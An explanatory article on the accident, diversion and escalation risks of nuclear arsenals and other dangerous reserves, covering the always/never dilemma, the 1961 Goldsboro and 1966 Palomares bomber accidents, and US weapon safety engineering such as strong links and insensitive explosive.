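# Accident risks of dangerous capabilities kept in reserve for deterrence

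## Why dangerous capabilities are kept in reserve

A deterrent reserve is a stock of dangerous weapons or tools that a state keeps usable but does not use, mainly so that rivals know it exists and hold back. Nuclear warheads are the largest and best documented case. Nine states own them, and nobody has exploded one in war since August 1945. These states must still store, guard and move the warheads and replace their ageing parts for decades, and any of this work can go wrong even when no leader intends to use them. Chemical munitions, dangerous germs and secret software exploits (tools that use a flaw in a program) raise much the same problem. Artificial intelligence has recently joined the list, because developers now train models that they judge too risky to release.

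### Striking second

Deterrence by retaliation means threatening potential attackers with so much harm in return that attacking isn't worth it. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that a country can deter an attack only with the weapons that would still work after it. He called this the ability to strike second. Many Western politicians and commentators in the 1950s assumed that owning hydrogen bombs was enough, but Wohlstetter argued that a surprise attack could destroy most of the bombs before they left the ground.

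He tested the point against a journalist's claim that ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He calculated that even if the bombers were spread over ten sites, each in a very strong shelter, the chance that one of them would survive the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million.

In Wohlstetter's account, a force that can strike second must overcome six obstacles. The first is to operate for years in peacetime at an affordable cost while keeping false alarms and accidents under control. The force must then survive the attack, and its commanders must be able to decide to retaliate and pass the order on. Finally, the weapons must reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy their targets.

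Land-based missiles create pressure to launch quickly. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that one incoming missile with several separately aimed warheads can destroy missiles in up to ten silos. A leader who waits to launch may lose them all, and Russia and the United States have for decades given this risk as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert. China is developing a similar posture.

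Wohlstetter recognized that making forces more alert, dispersed and mobile makes a calculated attack less likely but also makes an unintended war more likely, to a smaller but still significant extent. He did not think every protective measure raised this risk equally. When two forces can each wipe out the other, waiting is dangerous, as in a gun duel. A force that can survive an attack gives its owners time to check whether an alarm is real.

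The rival also has to believe the threat. In *Nuclear risk*, a briefing paper critical of the British arsenal, Ritchie (2014) lists what this requires: the ability to deliver the weapons, the political will to use them, a way to communicate both, and an understanding of how the particular opponent thinks. Ritchie doubts that governments can count on all of these, and concludes that deterrence depends on circumstances and is not guaranteed. His doubt affects whether a reserve is worth the risk of accidents, but that risk comes from storing and handling the weapons, whether or not he is right about deterrence.

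### Always and never

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, named the resulting problem the "always/never dilemma". In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Feaver (2017) says a government needs two assurances at once. Its weapons must always work when the legitimate leader orders their use, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy will be tempted to strike early. They must also never go off by accident or without authority, since a single detonation might start an exchange that nobody could stop.

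His plainest example is pre-delegation. A government that fears a first strike would kill its leaders or cut their communications can give field commanders, in advance, the authority and means to fire. An enemy can then no longer disarm the country by hitting the capital, which serves the "always" goal. But any of those commanders might fire without orders, or fire in the confusion of battle because he wrongly thinks the moment has come. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, goes further and argues that such arrangements make nuclear use more likely even when neither side has crossed the other's red lines.

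Governments can instead tighten control from the top, for instance with coded locks. Feaver warns of a "paradox of control", in which subordinates find ways around rules that threaten to leave them unable to do their jobs, and their superiors may not know. A chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict* adds a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more strictly than ordinary arms, and notes that some measures for meeting it make the first two harder to reconcile.

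Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied American nuclear accidents, developed the idea in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, a post by the blogger Milan, reproduces a passage in which Sagan writes that the military had been "asked to do the impossible". He thought the commands had performed worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected, and he blamed the limits of organisations in general, not incompetence. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command quoted in Borrie's *A Limit to Safety*, found the same conflict in the American and Soviet systems, and found that it was sharpest in a crisis.

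Procedures can occasionally ease the conflict. Wohlstetter's example is the "fail-safe" rule for American bombers. They took off on a serious but uncertain warning and turned back unless they received a specific order to continue. This made them harder to destroy on the ground, and if a radio failed, the crew would turn back rather than attack.

### The weapon and the three risks

A nuclear weapon has three essential parts: a core of fissile material, a layer of conventional high explosive around it, and an arming and firing circuit. The fissile material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whose atoms can split in a chain reaction. The circuit readies the weapon, then sends an electric pulse to detonators in the explosive. If the detonators fire together, the blast squeezes the core evenly from all sides until the chain reaction can grow fast enough to cause a nuclear explosion. In most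 modern warheads, this explosion sets off a second, larger stage. If the high explosive burns or goes off unevenly, it is more likely to break the core and scatter plutonium, with little or no nuclear explosion.

Ritchie quotes the British defence nuclear regulator as saying that a nuclear explosion requires several different inputs in a precise sequence, which only a planned missile flight supplies. The regulator says an accidental explosion is "not considered credible". Ritchie responds with a list of submarine collisions, fires and safety lapses, and judges the risk of a very serious accident to be very small but above zero. The risk depends largely on the safety devices in the circuit and on whether one event could defeat several of them together.

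Wohlstetter had already sorted what could go wrong into mechanical and electrical failures, aberrant behavior by people low in the chain of command, and governments misreading ambiguous signals. He called all of these accidents, but they have different remedies and should have different names.

An **accident**, in the narrower sense, is an unintended event that activates, damages or releases what is in the reserve, such as a fire that reaches a warhead or a gas shell that leaks. **Diversion** occurs when a weapon, material, tool or model reaches people with no authority to have it. This can happen through theft, copying, lost custody or the acts of an insider, a person with authorised access who misuses it or lets others use it. **Inadvertent escalation** occurs when a conflict starts or worsens because somebody mistakes an accident, an error or a false warning for a deliberate act.

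The strategist Thomas Schelling wrote in December 1960, in the magazine now called Air & Space Forces Magazine, that accidents lead to war only by triggering decisions that cause it. A government can therefore reduce the risk of war by improving the conditions under which leaders decide, for example by giving them more time, as well as by preventing accidents.

### From separate parts to high alert

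Readiness is how quickly a reserve can go into action, and each step up changes which risk matters most.

Weapons kept as dismantled parts in separate stores are the slowest to use. South Africa kept its six weapons this way, and assembling them required political, military and scientific representatives, according to Narang (2019) in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (nuclear command, control and communications). An accidental nuclear explosion is practically impossible while the core and explosive are apart. The remaining risk is diversion, chiefly of fissile material. Stocks of this material can be large even where nobody counts them as weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, the Federation of American Scientists' running count, that the United States stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads.

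China stores the vast majority of its warheads fully assembled in bunkers, away from their missiles, and Pakistan is thought to store all of its warheads this way. Because the explosive and core are kept together, a fire can scatter plutonium, and a thief could steal a whole weapon instead of material for one. Narang observes that central storage keeps extremists out but does not necessarily stop insiders.

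The risk of an accident rises once warheads are fitted to missiles or sent to bomber bases, because the weapons are then near rocket fuel or aircraft and are handled daily. Wohlstetter expected any large increase in armed bombers on airborne alert to raise this risk. More people also gain physical control of the weapons. Narang writes that the crew of a British missile submarine has everything it needs on board to launch.

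High alert, the last step, mainly raises the risk of inadvertent escalation, since leaders may have only minutes to judge a warning. Borrie describes such systems as "tightly coupled", sociologist Charles Perrow's term for systems with so little slack between their parts that a fault in one directly affects the next. Some governments and experts have long wanted missiles taken off alert for this reason. The states that own the missiles reply that their silos are vulnerable to attack.

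Kristensen and Korda put the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired and waiting for dismantlement. Some 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The count by Kristensen and colleagues breaks the stockpiles down by country:

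| State | Deployed | In storage | Military stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The American figure includes about 100 bombs at bases in Europe. The Indian figure of 12 is the country's stockpile minus its stored warheads, and it fits the estimate that one submarine occasionally carries some warheads on patrol. The two counts agree closely, but they share authors, so neither confirms the other. Most nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about their arsenals, and the estimates for the smaller arsenals are rough. SIPRI expects the world total, which has fallen since the Cold War, to start rising because dismantlement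 is slowing while new deployments speed up (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

A snapshot like this makes the states in the lower rows look safer than they are. Narang argues that every nuclear state gives its forces the ability to fire at some point, and that the important question is when. Pakistan keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime, but early in a war with India it would probably have to assemble them, move them towards the front and give up much of that control. Soldiers with little practice would be doing this under extreme stress. Low readiness is safer in peacetime, but some of the danger it avoids returns in the first days of a crisis.

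### Stocks that deter and stocks that do not

Three kinds of dangerous reserve need to be distinguished because the always/never dilemma affects them to very different degrees, though people often call them all deterrents.

A stockpile kept for deterrence has to be usable, and rivals have to know about it. Nuclear arsenals meet both conditions, as did, broadly, the chemical munitions that the United States and the Soviet Union stockpiled during the Cold War. The Soviet biological weapons programme fits less well. It made weapons for use, but Moscow hid it, and a weapon can't deter rivals who don't know about it. Zero-day exploits, which attack flaws unknown to those who could repair them, are also hard to use as a deterrent, because showing one to a rival can lead to a repair that makes it useless. Intelligence agencies keep them mostly for spying.

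Some stocks are kept for defensive research, so that scientists can develop vaccines, treatments and detectors. The remaining smallpox virus, held in one American and one Russian laboratory, is an example. The US Army's anthrax, to which the FBI traced the letters that killed five people in 2001, was also kept for research. No one needs to use these germs at short notice, so there is no pressure to keep them always ready, but leaks and insiders are just as much of a danger.

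The last kind is a capability that its owner withholds because release seems unsafe. Most held-back AI models, which a developer has trained but not released to the public, are of this kind. Some are unused, while others are used inside the company or by selected outsiders. So far, the claim that such a model could also deter a rival comes from press reports and arguments by people outside the companies. A developer that wanted only to prevent misuse could shut the model down without losing anything, whereas a state would lose something by giving up its deterrent. In practice, though, developers often want to keep using the model themselves.

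The owner of a dangerous AI model mainly has to guard its weights, the file of numbers, often many billions of them, set during training. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable computers. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft as they would a missing warhead, and recovering one copy does nothing about the others. The file is inert in storage, and the model can do harm by accident only when somebody runs it.

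## How a nuclear weapon is kept from detonating by accident

Shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell onto farmland. Each had a yield of about 3.8 megatons, some 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither exploded. Most of the continuing disagreement about how close they came concerns one switch.

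The B-52G bomber that crashed near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base was on airborne alert, flying with two nuclear bombs on board. Bickelman's *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) described the accident for Sandia, the laboratory that designs the arming and safing systems of American nuclear weapons. During refuelling, the tanker crew saw fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The leak grew until the bomber lost 37,000 pounds of fuel in about two minutes, and the pilot lost control while preparing to land. Five of the eight men on board survived, and they reported that both bombs were still in the aircraft and all the switches were on "safe" when they bailed out.

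### The firing sequence

To use a Mark 39 in war, the crew had to do two things before dropping it. They pulled a lanyard to remove the safing pins, which held the bomb's arming rods in place. They also operated two switches in the aircraft, which sent a 28-volt signal to an arm/safe switch inside the bomb and turned it from "safe" to "arm". Once they released the bomb, the rest was automatic:

1. The arming rods slid out as the bomb left the aircraft. This set off a small generator, and its single electric pulse started a low-voltage battery and a 42-second timer.
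2. When the bomb had fallen far enough, a pressure switch closed and passed current to the arm/safe switch. If that switch was on "arm", the current went on to a second safing switch, which connected a high-voltage battery to the firing set, the unit that powers the detonators.
3. When the timer ran out, it started the high-voltage battery, which charged the firing set.
4. When the bomb hit the ground, a contact in its nose closed and the firing set discharged into the detonators.

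At Goldsboro the break-up of the aircraft carried out many of these steps without any action by the crew.

| Part of the sequence | Bomb 1 (parachute opened) | Bomb 2 (fell freely) |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Pulled out | Pulled out |
| Generator and low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| 42-second timer | Ran to the end | Stopped after 12 to 15 seconds |
| Pressure switch | All contacts closed | Two contacts closed |
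| Arm/safe switch | On "safe" | Indicator on "arm", contacts never moved to "arm" |
| Second safing switch | On "safe" | Destroyed on impact |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Firing set | Not charged | Not charged |
| Nose contact | Crushed | Crushed |

Bomb 1 came closer to detonating. The holes for its safing pins were undamaged, so Bickelman inferred that the pins had slid out lengthwise, much as if a crew member had pulled them. He thought the fuselage had pulled on the lanyard as it tore apart. The parachute then slowed the bomb enough for the timer to finish. The second safing switch gave no separate protection, because it moved only when the arm/safe switch let current through to it. Only the arm/safe switch kept the firing set from charging.

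Bomb 2 left the aircraft at a lower altitude, and its parachute failed to open. It hit the ground long before the timer finished, so its high-voltage battery never started. When a disposal team dug the arm/safe switch out of the mud, the indicator pointed to "arm", which alarmed the officer in charge, Jack ReVelle. Sandia's engineers later found that the impact had turned the indicator and torn apart the inside of the switch.

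### How close it came

Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a secret memo in October 1969. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history by the Sandia engineer Weaver, quotes his conclusion that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a catastrophe. Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb and found that the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. When the memo became public, the press report *B-52 Crash Nearly Caused Nuclear Explosion Over North Carolina* (2013) also quoted his judgment that the Mark 39 "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role".

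The argument that people have overstated the danger goes back to the first investigation. Bickelman reported that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally and that no hazard had resulted. He called the arm/safe switch the bomb's primary safing device. The crew had never armed the bomb, and the switch kept it from firing, as intended.

Some later accounts exaggerated how close the bombs came to detonating. In June 2014 the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) made public a second Sandia analysis of the two bombs, under a headline that described one of them as "virtually 'armed'" when it crashed. Boing Boing (2014) reported that Bomb 2 could have detonated if the shock had not also damaged the contacts in its switch. This is wrong, because even with a working switch in the "arm" position, the bomb would have had no high voltage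 to charge its firing set. The Archive's account, updated a day after the Boing Boing item, describes Bomb 2 as "not close to detonation".

The objection is much weaker for Bomb 1. A single switch is good protection only if an accident can't turn it, and this one turned whenever 28 volts reached it from any source. The wire that carried the signal ran through the aircraft alongside other wiring, and Jones thought a mid-air break-up could credibly bring a live wire into contact with it. Weaver reports that crews had already flown with the switch on "arm" by mistake, because of shorted wires or human error. Another Sandia engineer, Charlie Burks, later counted thirty-odd cases in which such switches had operated inadvertently. R. N. Brodie, who wrote a history of weapon safety for Sandia in 1987, concluded that if Bomb 1's switch had been turned to "arm" in this way before the break-up, the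 bomb would have exploded with a nuclear yield.

Nobody knows how likely a short circuit was that night. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said two years later that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion. He had the mechanism roughly right, but his words suggest that he knew the odds. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, attributed the lack of an explosion partly to luck in *Ghosts in the Machine* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013).

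A year before the Goldsboro crash, officials had approved a replacement for the arm/safe switch. When set to "safe", the new switch also kept the low-voltage battery from starting, so the bomb would have no electrical power. Neither Goldsboro bomb had the new switch yet. After the accident, the military withdrew the remaining unmodified bombs from deployment until technicians had replaced their switches. Within weeks another B-52, carrying modified bombs, crashed in California. The low-voltage batteries in one of the bombs fired anyway, probably because a damaged cable let current bypass the new switch.

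### Sealed bombs

The wiring mattered so much because the design of the weapons had changed. In the first American bombs the fissile core was a separate piece, and crews inserted it shortly before use. Weaver counts more than 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960, but the early accidents posed no risk of a nuclear explosion because the core was kept apart. In the late 1950s the United States moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, which leave the factory with the core already inside the explosive. These were quicker to use and safer to handle. From then on, safety depended on keeping electricity away from the detonators and on how the explosive behaved in a crash or fire.

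In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that its probability "approaches zero". A Sandia study completed a year later, apparently drafted by a young physicist named Carl Carlson, described safety as a matter of "playing percentages". Carlson thought that absolute safety was impossible as long as the military wanted weapons it could use quickly.

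Many early safety devices were sensors that detected a fall, a change in air pressure or an acceleration, to confirm that a bomb was on its way to a target. But they responded the same way when a bomb fell out of a broken aircraft. Careless unloading could also start the firing sequence. The first entry in an appendix to the Department of Defense's *Accidents and Incidents* (1967) concerns a Mark 6 training bomb, which contained no live explosive. Technicians lowered it from a bomber without disconnecting its arming wires. The wires pulled out, the normal firing sequence began, and current reached the detonators. According to the entry, very similar accidents had ended the same way.

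Such sensors made more sense for missile warheads, since nothing in a warehouse or on a lorry resembles the long acceleration of a launch. Even so, the Army resisted them in the late 1950s, arguing that an extra switch was another part that could fail in war. This conflict between safety and reliability is the always/never dilemma. Sandia's managers did not help by calling the devices "goofproofers". According to William Stevens, a Sandia safety engineer whose history the National Security Archive (2022) obtained, Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

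### The limits of 1968

By the late 1960s, American agencies were calculating the risk in ways that made their figures impossible to compare. Some estimated the chance of a nuclear explosion once an accident had happened, while others also factored in the chance of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or the whole stockpile, or a single year or the weapon's lifetime. An early Pentagon study had assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions if they happened about as often as great natural disasters. From this it derived limits on the yearly chance of an accidental explosion: 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for the smaller atomic bombs.

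Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, replaced these figures in 1968 with fixed limits that still apply:

| Situation | Highest permitted probability of a nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | One in a billion per weapon, over its lifetime |
| An abnormal environment, such as a crash or fire | One in a million per weapon, for each accident |
| High explosive set off at any single point | One in a million |

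The first two limits apply before a weapon receives its "pre-arm" signal, the first deliberate step towards using it. For the third, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995) gives the threshold for a nuclear detonation as a yield equal to four pounds of TNT.

The figure for accidents applies only once an accident has happened. It doesn't limit how often weapons may crash or burn, so a government can meet it while flying large numbers of bombs around. The figure for normal conditions applies to one weapon, and Mello calculates that this comes to roughly one in 100,000 for the whole arsenal over a few decades. Sandia's safety department, set up at about the same time, thought that existing methods could not verify probabilities this low.

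### When the explosive goes off or burns

A bullet, a flying fragment or a hard impact is likely to set off the high explosive at one point, and the uneven blast then tends to scatter the core. **One-point safety** requires that a weapon give almost no nuclear yield when this happens, wherever that point is. Designers must achieve this through the design of the explosive and core, so that no part has to operate during the accident. They may not rely on a mechanical blocking device, which could be missing or broken.

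The requirement covers only detonations that start at a single point in the explosive. If a rocket motor explodes beside a warhead, or a neighbouring warhead goes off, the shock may set off the explosive in several places at once. Los Alamos, one of the two laboratories that design the nuclear components, considered in 1960 and again in 1975 whether one weapon detonating by accident could set off others stored next to it. Engineers called this the "popcorn" problem. A 1975 letter to the Atomic Energy Commission conceded that "there may be a problem". The military has since made safety against detonation at several points a further aim.

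The high explosive in a one-point-safe weapon can still detonate and spread plutonium. **Insensitive high explosive** makes that much less likely, because an impact or fire will hardly ever detonate it. In a fire it burns, and some plutonium burns with it, but the particles are larger than those from an explosion, travel less far and are harder to inhale. A government panel under the physicist Sidney Drell estimated in 1990 that burning would contaminate about one square kilometre, while an explosion could contaminate about a hundred. Insensitive explosive releases less energy, so a warhead that uses it must be heavier or less powerful. It can also fail as it ages, which would make the weapon less reliable but no less safe. John Immele of Los Alamos said in 1994 that a cracked charge might not detonate all the way across when it should.

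Some weapons also have a fire-resistant pit, a plutonium core inside a shell of heat-resistant metal. The shell can keep the plutonium contained during a jet fuel fire, at about 1,000 degrees Celsius. It can't reliably withstand burning rocket propellant, at around 2,000 degrees, and it is no use if the explosive detonates. The shell therefore adds little safety to missile warheads or to any weapon that lacks insensitive explosive.

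### Strong links and weak links

Neither of these measures stops an electrical fault from firing all the detonators together, as the crew would in war. This was the danger at Goldsboro. Sandia's new safety department began exposing weapon parts to fire and crushing, and the results surprised its own engineers. Circuit boards melted and connected circuits that should have stayed apart. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead touched, and impacts or stray currents forced switches closed. The department showed the charred parts to visiting officials.

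Its engineers concluded that they could never foresee every accident. Instead of trying to predict where stray current would go, they designed a system to keep the weapon safe wherever it went. They called it Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety and completed it in 1972. It has four main elements:

- The **exclusion region** is a sealed metal enclosure around the detonators, the firing set and the other parts that a detonation needs. It answers lightning, short circuits and loose wires. Because the metal conducts electricity around the outside, stray current does not reach the parts within, and no device has to detect the fault or react to it.
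- The **strong link** is a mechanical switch that closes off an opening in this enclosure. Every weapon needs such openings, since the genuine firing signal has to get in. Engineers build the link so that any damage severe enough to break it leaves it open, with the circuit interrupted.
- The **unique signal** is the only input that closes a strong link. It is a long, specific pattern of pulses which engineers chose because nothing in an aircraft or a fire is likely to produce it. The weapon does not store the pattern, so a short circuit inside cannot release it. If a wrong pattern arrives, the link locks permanently in the safe position.
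- The **weak link** answers a fire or crushing so severe that the enclosure and strong links would eventually give way. It is a part without which the weapon cannot fire, and it contains, for example, a material that melts at a known, fairly low temperature. The fire therefore disables the weapon before it can breach the barriers.

A strong link of this kind would have addressed Jones's main complaint about the Mark 39. Steady current from a crossed wire could turn the old arm/safe switch, but it would not reproduce the coded pattern that a strong link requires. Strong links do not stop a person who has the right equipment and intends to fire the weapon. Separate code locks are used for that.

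Each weapon has two strong links. The crew's coded signal closes one, and the other closes only when the weapon follows the right flight path. The Drell panel reported that tests and analysis supported a failure rate below one in a thousand for a single link across a very wide range of accidents. If the two links fail independently, multiplying their failure rates puts the chance that both fail below Walske's figure of one in a million.

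Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the links fail independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event defeats several safeguards together. If one accident in 10,000 ruined both links at once, the true risk would be about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure given by multiplying. At Goldsboro, the aircraft's break-up alone pulled the pins, drew the rods and started the batteries. Weaver points out that independence is harder to secure in more complex designs.

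### The slow replacement of older weapons

The first weapons with the new system entered service in 1977. Almost every type in the stockpile of the 1970s needed some alteration to meet the standard, but the Pentagon and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for a general refit and mostly waited for new models. In 1990 only half the stockpile had the system.

In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, warned the authorities in writing that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft had safety problems and that the government should retire or modify them. Stevens recalled that the response was "mostly delaying actions". When Sandia's staff showed defence officials the burned circuit boards, some were furious because they took the display as an attack on their management of the stockpile. Other officials reasoned that no weapon had ever gone off by accident and that commissioning further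 studies was enough.

Those studies identified four weapons that needed urgent attention: the B28 and B53 bombs, the Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile and the Genie air-to-air rocket. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, and the changes that followed improved safety. But Brodie's history, finished about seven years later, still listed the same four weapons as a concern.

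The W69 warhead on the Short-Range Attack Missile, which bombers carried on alert, was another case. Stevens described how senior officials at the Pentagon and the Department of Energy evaded questions about its safety. They succeeded until Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapon laboratories testified before Congress and the Washington Post reported the matter. By the end of 1990 the defence secretary, Richard Cheney, had permanently banned crews from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

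Congress received the Drell panel's report in December of that year. The panel used more detailed computer calculations than earlier reviewers had, and found that for some warheads the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than the government had believed. It did not name most of them publicly. It also found that most weapons lacked the best available protection against scattering plutonium, and it singled out the Trident II submarine missile. The missile's W88 warheads contain ordinary high explosive and sit in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor, whose propellant can also detonate. The panel wanted every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft to have both insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit.

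The U.S. government dealt with much of this risk by changing how it handled and deployed weapons. The Navy began loading Trident missiles into submarines before attaching their warheads. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert in September 1991, and their weapons went into storage bunkers. The military also retired many of the oldest weapon types.

In 1995 Mello could name only two weapons without the full electrical system, the B53 bomb and the W62 missile warhead, and the military was retiring both. Weaver, writing in 2014, assumed that every type then in service had the system and met Walske's limits. Fewer types use insensitive explosive. The B61 bomb and the W80 cruise missile warhead have it, but the W76 and W88 warheads on submarine missiles and the W78 on some land-based missiles do not. Mello expected the START II arms treaty to eliminate the W78, but the treaty never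 took effect and the warhead stayed in service.

The laboratories check the stockpile against the limits each year. *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary of a talk by former Sandia director Jill Hruby, describes the method. Staff take about 13 weapons of each type, remove the nuclear components and test the remaining parts, in some cases by dropping, burning or submerging them or striking them with artificial lightning. If one weapon in ten has a particular defect, two years of these tests have a more than 90% chance of finding it, but a much rarer defect could go undetected for a long time.

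Other nuclear states publish far less about their designs. Studies in the mid-1990s by Sandia and a NATO workshop recommended that the five recognised nuclear powers exchange safety methods informally, and Weaver suggests including India and Pakistan. The studies also considered the risk that a state with safer weapons would feel able to keep them at higher readiness.

### Whether to redesign the remaining warheads

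The designers of the W88 warhead left out insensitive explosive because using it would have meant that the missile carried fewer warheads, flew less far or delivered less powerful ones. In 1993 John Deutch, a senior defence official, told Congress that refitting the warhead with it was not worth the cost of more than $3 billion. An admiral in charge of the Navy's missile programme saw no gain in safety at all.

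Mello made the fullest case against redesign, in a paper for Tri-Valley CAREs, a group critical of the weapon laboratories. He had a political aim, since he believed the laboratories were using safety to protect their budgets after the Cold War, but his argument rests largely on other people's figures. The physicists Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel had estimated that if ten W88 warheads exploded without a nuclear yield at a submarine base upwind of Seattle, about 1,000 people would eventually die of cancer. If the chance of such an accident were one in a thousand each year, which they assumed only for the sake of argument, the expected toll would be one death a year. Refitting the warheads for $1 billion would then cost around $100 million for each death prevented, compared with $300,000 or less for road safety measures.

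The accident rate in this calculation is a guess, and the toll leaves out the cost of evacuating and cleaning up a city, but the gap is too wide for moderate corrections to close. The Navy's new loading procedure, which came after the original estimate, widens it further.

The need for nuclear tests was the other obstacle. Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapon laboratory, estimated that each redesigned warhead would need about three test explosions for a fire-resistant pit and six for insensitive explosive. Without tests, the military could not be sure the new version worked. Drell himself came to oppose changes to the nuclear components. He and Bob Peurifoy argued that a lasting ban on tests, and the limits on proliferation it would support, would do more for nuclear safety than better protection for part of the American arsenal.

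Their argument is strong for the risk it addresses, which is that weapons already fitted with strong links could still scatter plutonium. It doesn't justify the earlier delay in fitting those links. They guard against a full nuclear explosion, and engineers could usually add them without touching the nuclear components. Weaver also warns against treating the matter as closed, since most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s believed their weapons were safe until accidents and tests showed otherwise. Much of the saving comes from keeping bombs out of aircraft. If a government put armed bombers back on alert, crashes would again be the main danger, and the protection the Drell panel wanted for airborne weapons would be worth much more.

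## Crashes and fires with weapons on alert

Strong links and insensitive explosive limit what a crash or fire can do to a warhead, but the number of crashes and fires depends mainly on how ready a government keeps its weapons. According to *Nuclear Weapon Accidents*, a note from the Stimson Center in Washington, weapons are most prone to accidents while being moved. The danger grows with the number of vehicles carrying them, and that number can rise sharply in a crisis.

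The Pentagon's list of 32 American accidents between 1950 and 1980 fits this pattern. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (Center for Defense Information, 1981) reprints the full list with critical comments. Aircraft were involved in 27 of the accidents, and three happened to missiles at their launch sites. Only one began in a weapons store, in 1963, when explosive from bombs that workers were dismantling caught fire and exploded. The remaining accident happened at sea in 1968, and the Pentagon kept its details secret.

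Three of the accidents happened on the ground during practice alerts. In January 1958 a wheel broke on a B-47 bomber with a bomb on board during a simulated take-off, and the aircraft burned for seven hours. A year later, at a base in the Pacific, an F-100 fighter's fuel tanks fell off and exploded when somebody pressed the starter. In December 1964, as B-58 bombers taxied in line at an icy base in Indiana, the jet blast from one helped push the next off the taxiway. The second bomber caught fire, its navigator died ejecting, and parts of its five nuclear weapons burned.

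A missile that must launch within minutes has to be kept fuelled, so it can catch fire where it stands. In 1960 a BOMARC air defence missile in New Jersey was being kept ready to launch within two minutes when a helium tank burst and ruptured the fuel tanks. The fire destroyed the warhead, and water from the fire hoses carried contamination about 100 feet. Keeping missiles ready also brings repair crews close to live weapons. In 1964 two airmen were repairing the security system of a Minuteman silo in South Dakota when a small rocket fired and the warhead fell 75 feet to the floor.

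Long hours probably add to the risk. Crews on armed patrol flew for about a day at a time and refuelled in the air. The official summaries do not list fatigue as a cause of any of the three accidents described below, but they rarely explain why somebody made a mistake.

Some precautions against one kind of accident also made another more dangerous. Crews used to remove the locking pin from a bomb during take-off and landing so that they could drop it in an emergency. In May 1957 a bomb fell out near Albuquerque while someone was removing the pin, and its conventional explosive went off. In March 1958 another bomber accidentally dropped a bomb on Mars Bluff, South Carolina, where the explosion wrecked a house and injured six people. The Air Force then ordered crews to keep bombs locked in. According to the Center for Defense Information, this made accidental drops less likely but crashes more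 hazardous.

### Armed bombers in the air

**Airborne alert** meant keeping some armed bombers in flight at all times, so that they could retaliate even if every base was gone. Wohlstetter had described how a surprise attack could destroy the bombers at their bases. By July 1961 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, had about half its aircraft ready to take off within 15 minutes, but even this might be too slow against missiles.

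In the early 1960s as many as 50 to 70 B-52s were in the air at once. They flew long routes over the Arctic and the Mediterranean and refuelled from tankers on the way, which meant flying two large aircraft within a few metres of each other. The danger was already known, because in 1959 a B-52 carrying two nuclear weapons had collided with its tanker over Kentucky, killing eight men.

### Palomares, 1966

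On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs was returning from the Mediterranean to Seymour Johnson, the base near Goldsboro. It met a tanker over the Spanish coast for its third refuelling, and the two aircraft collided. The Air Force did not publish the cause, but the Center for Defense Information reports the common belief that the tanker's refuelling boom struck the bomber and ripped it open. The bomber broke up and the tanker's fuel ignited. All four men in the tanker and three of the seven in the bomber died.

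The bombs fell on and around the farming village of Palomares. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2024), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes what happened to each. One landed near the beach with only slight damage. The conventional explosive in two others went off when they hit the ground, scattering about nine kilograms of plutonium, uranium and americium over 2.3 square kilometres. The fourth fell into the sea. A fisherman, Francisco Simó, had seen where it went down, and the Navy raised it intact from a depth of nearly 800 metres, 80 days after the accident. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

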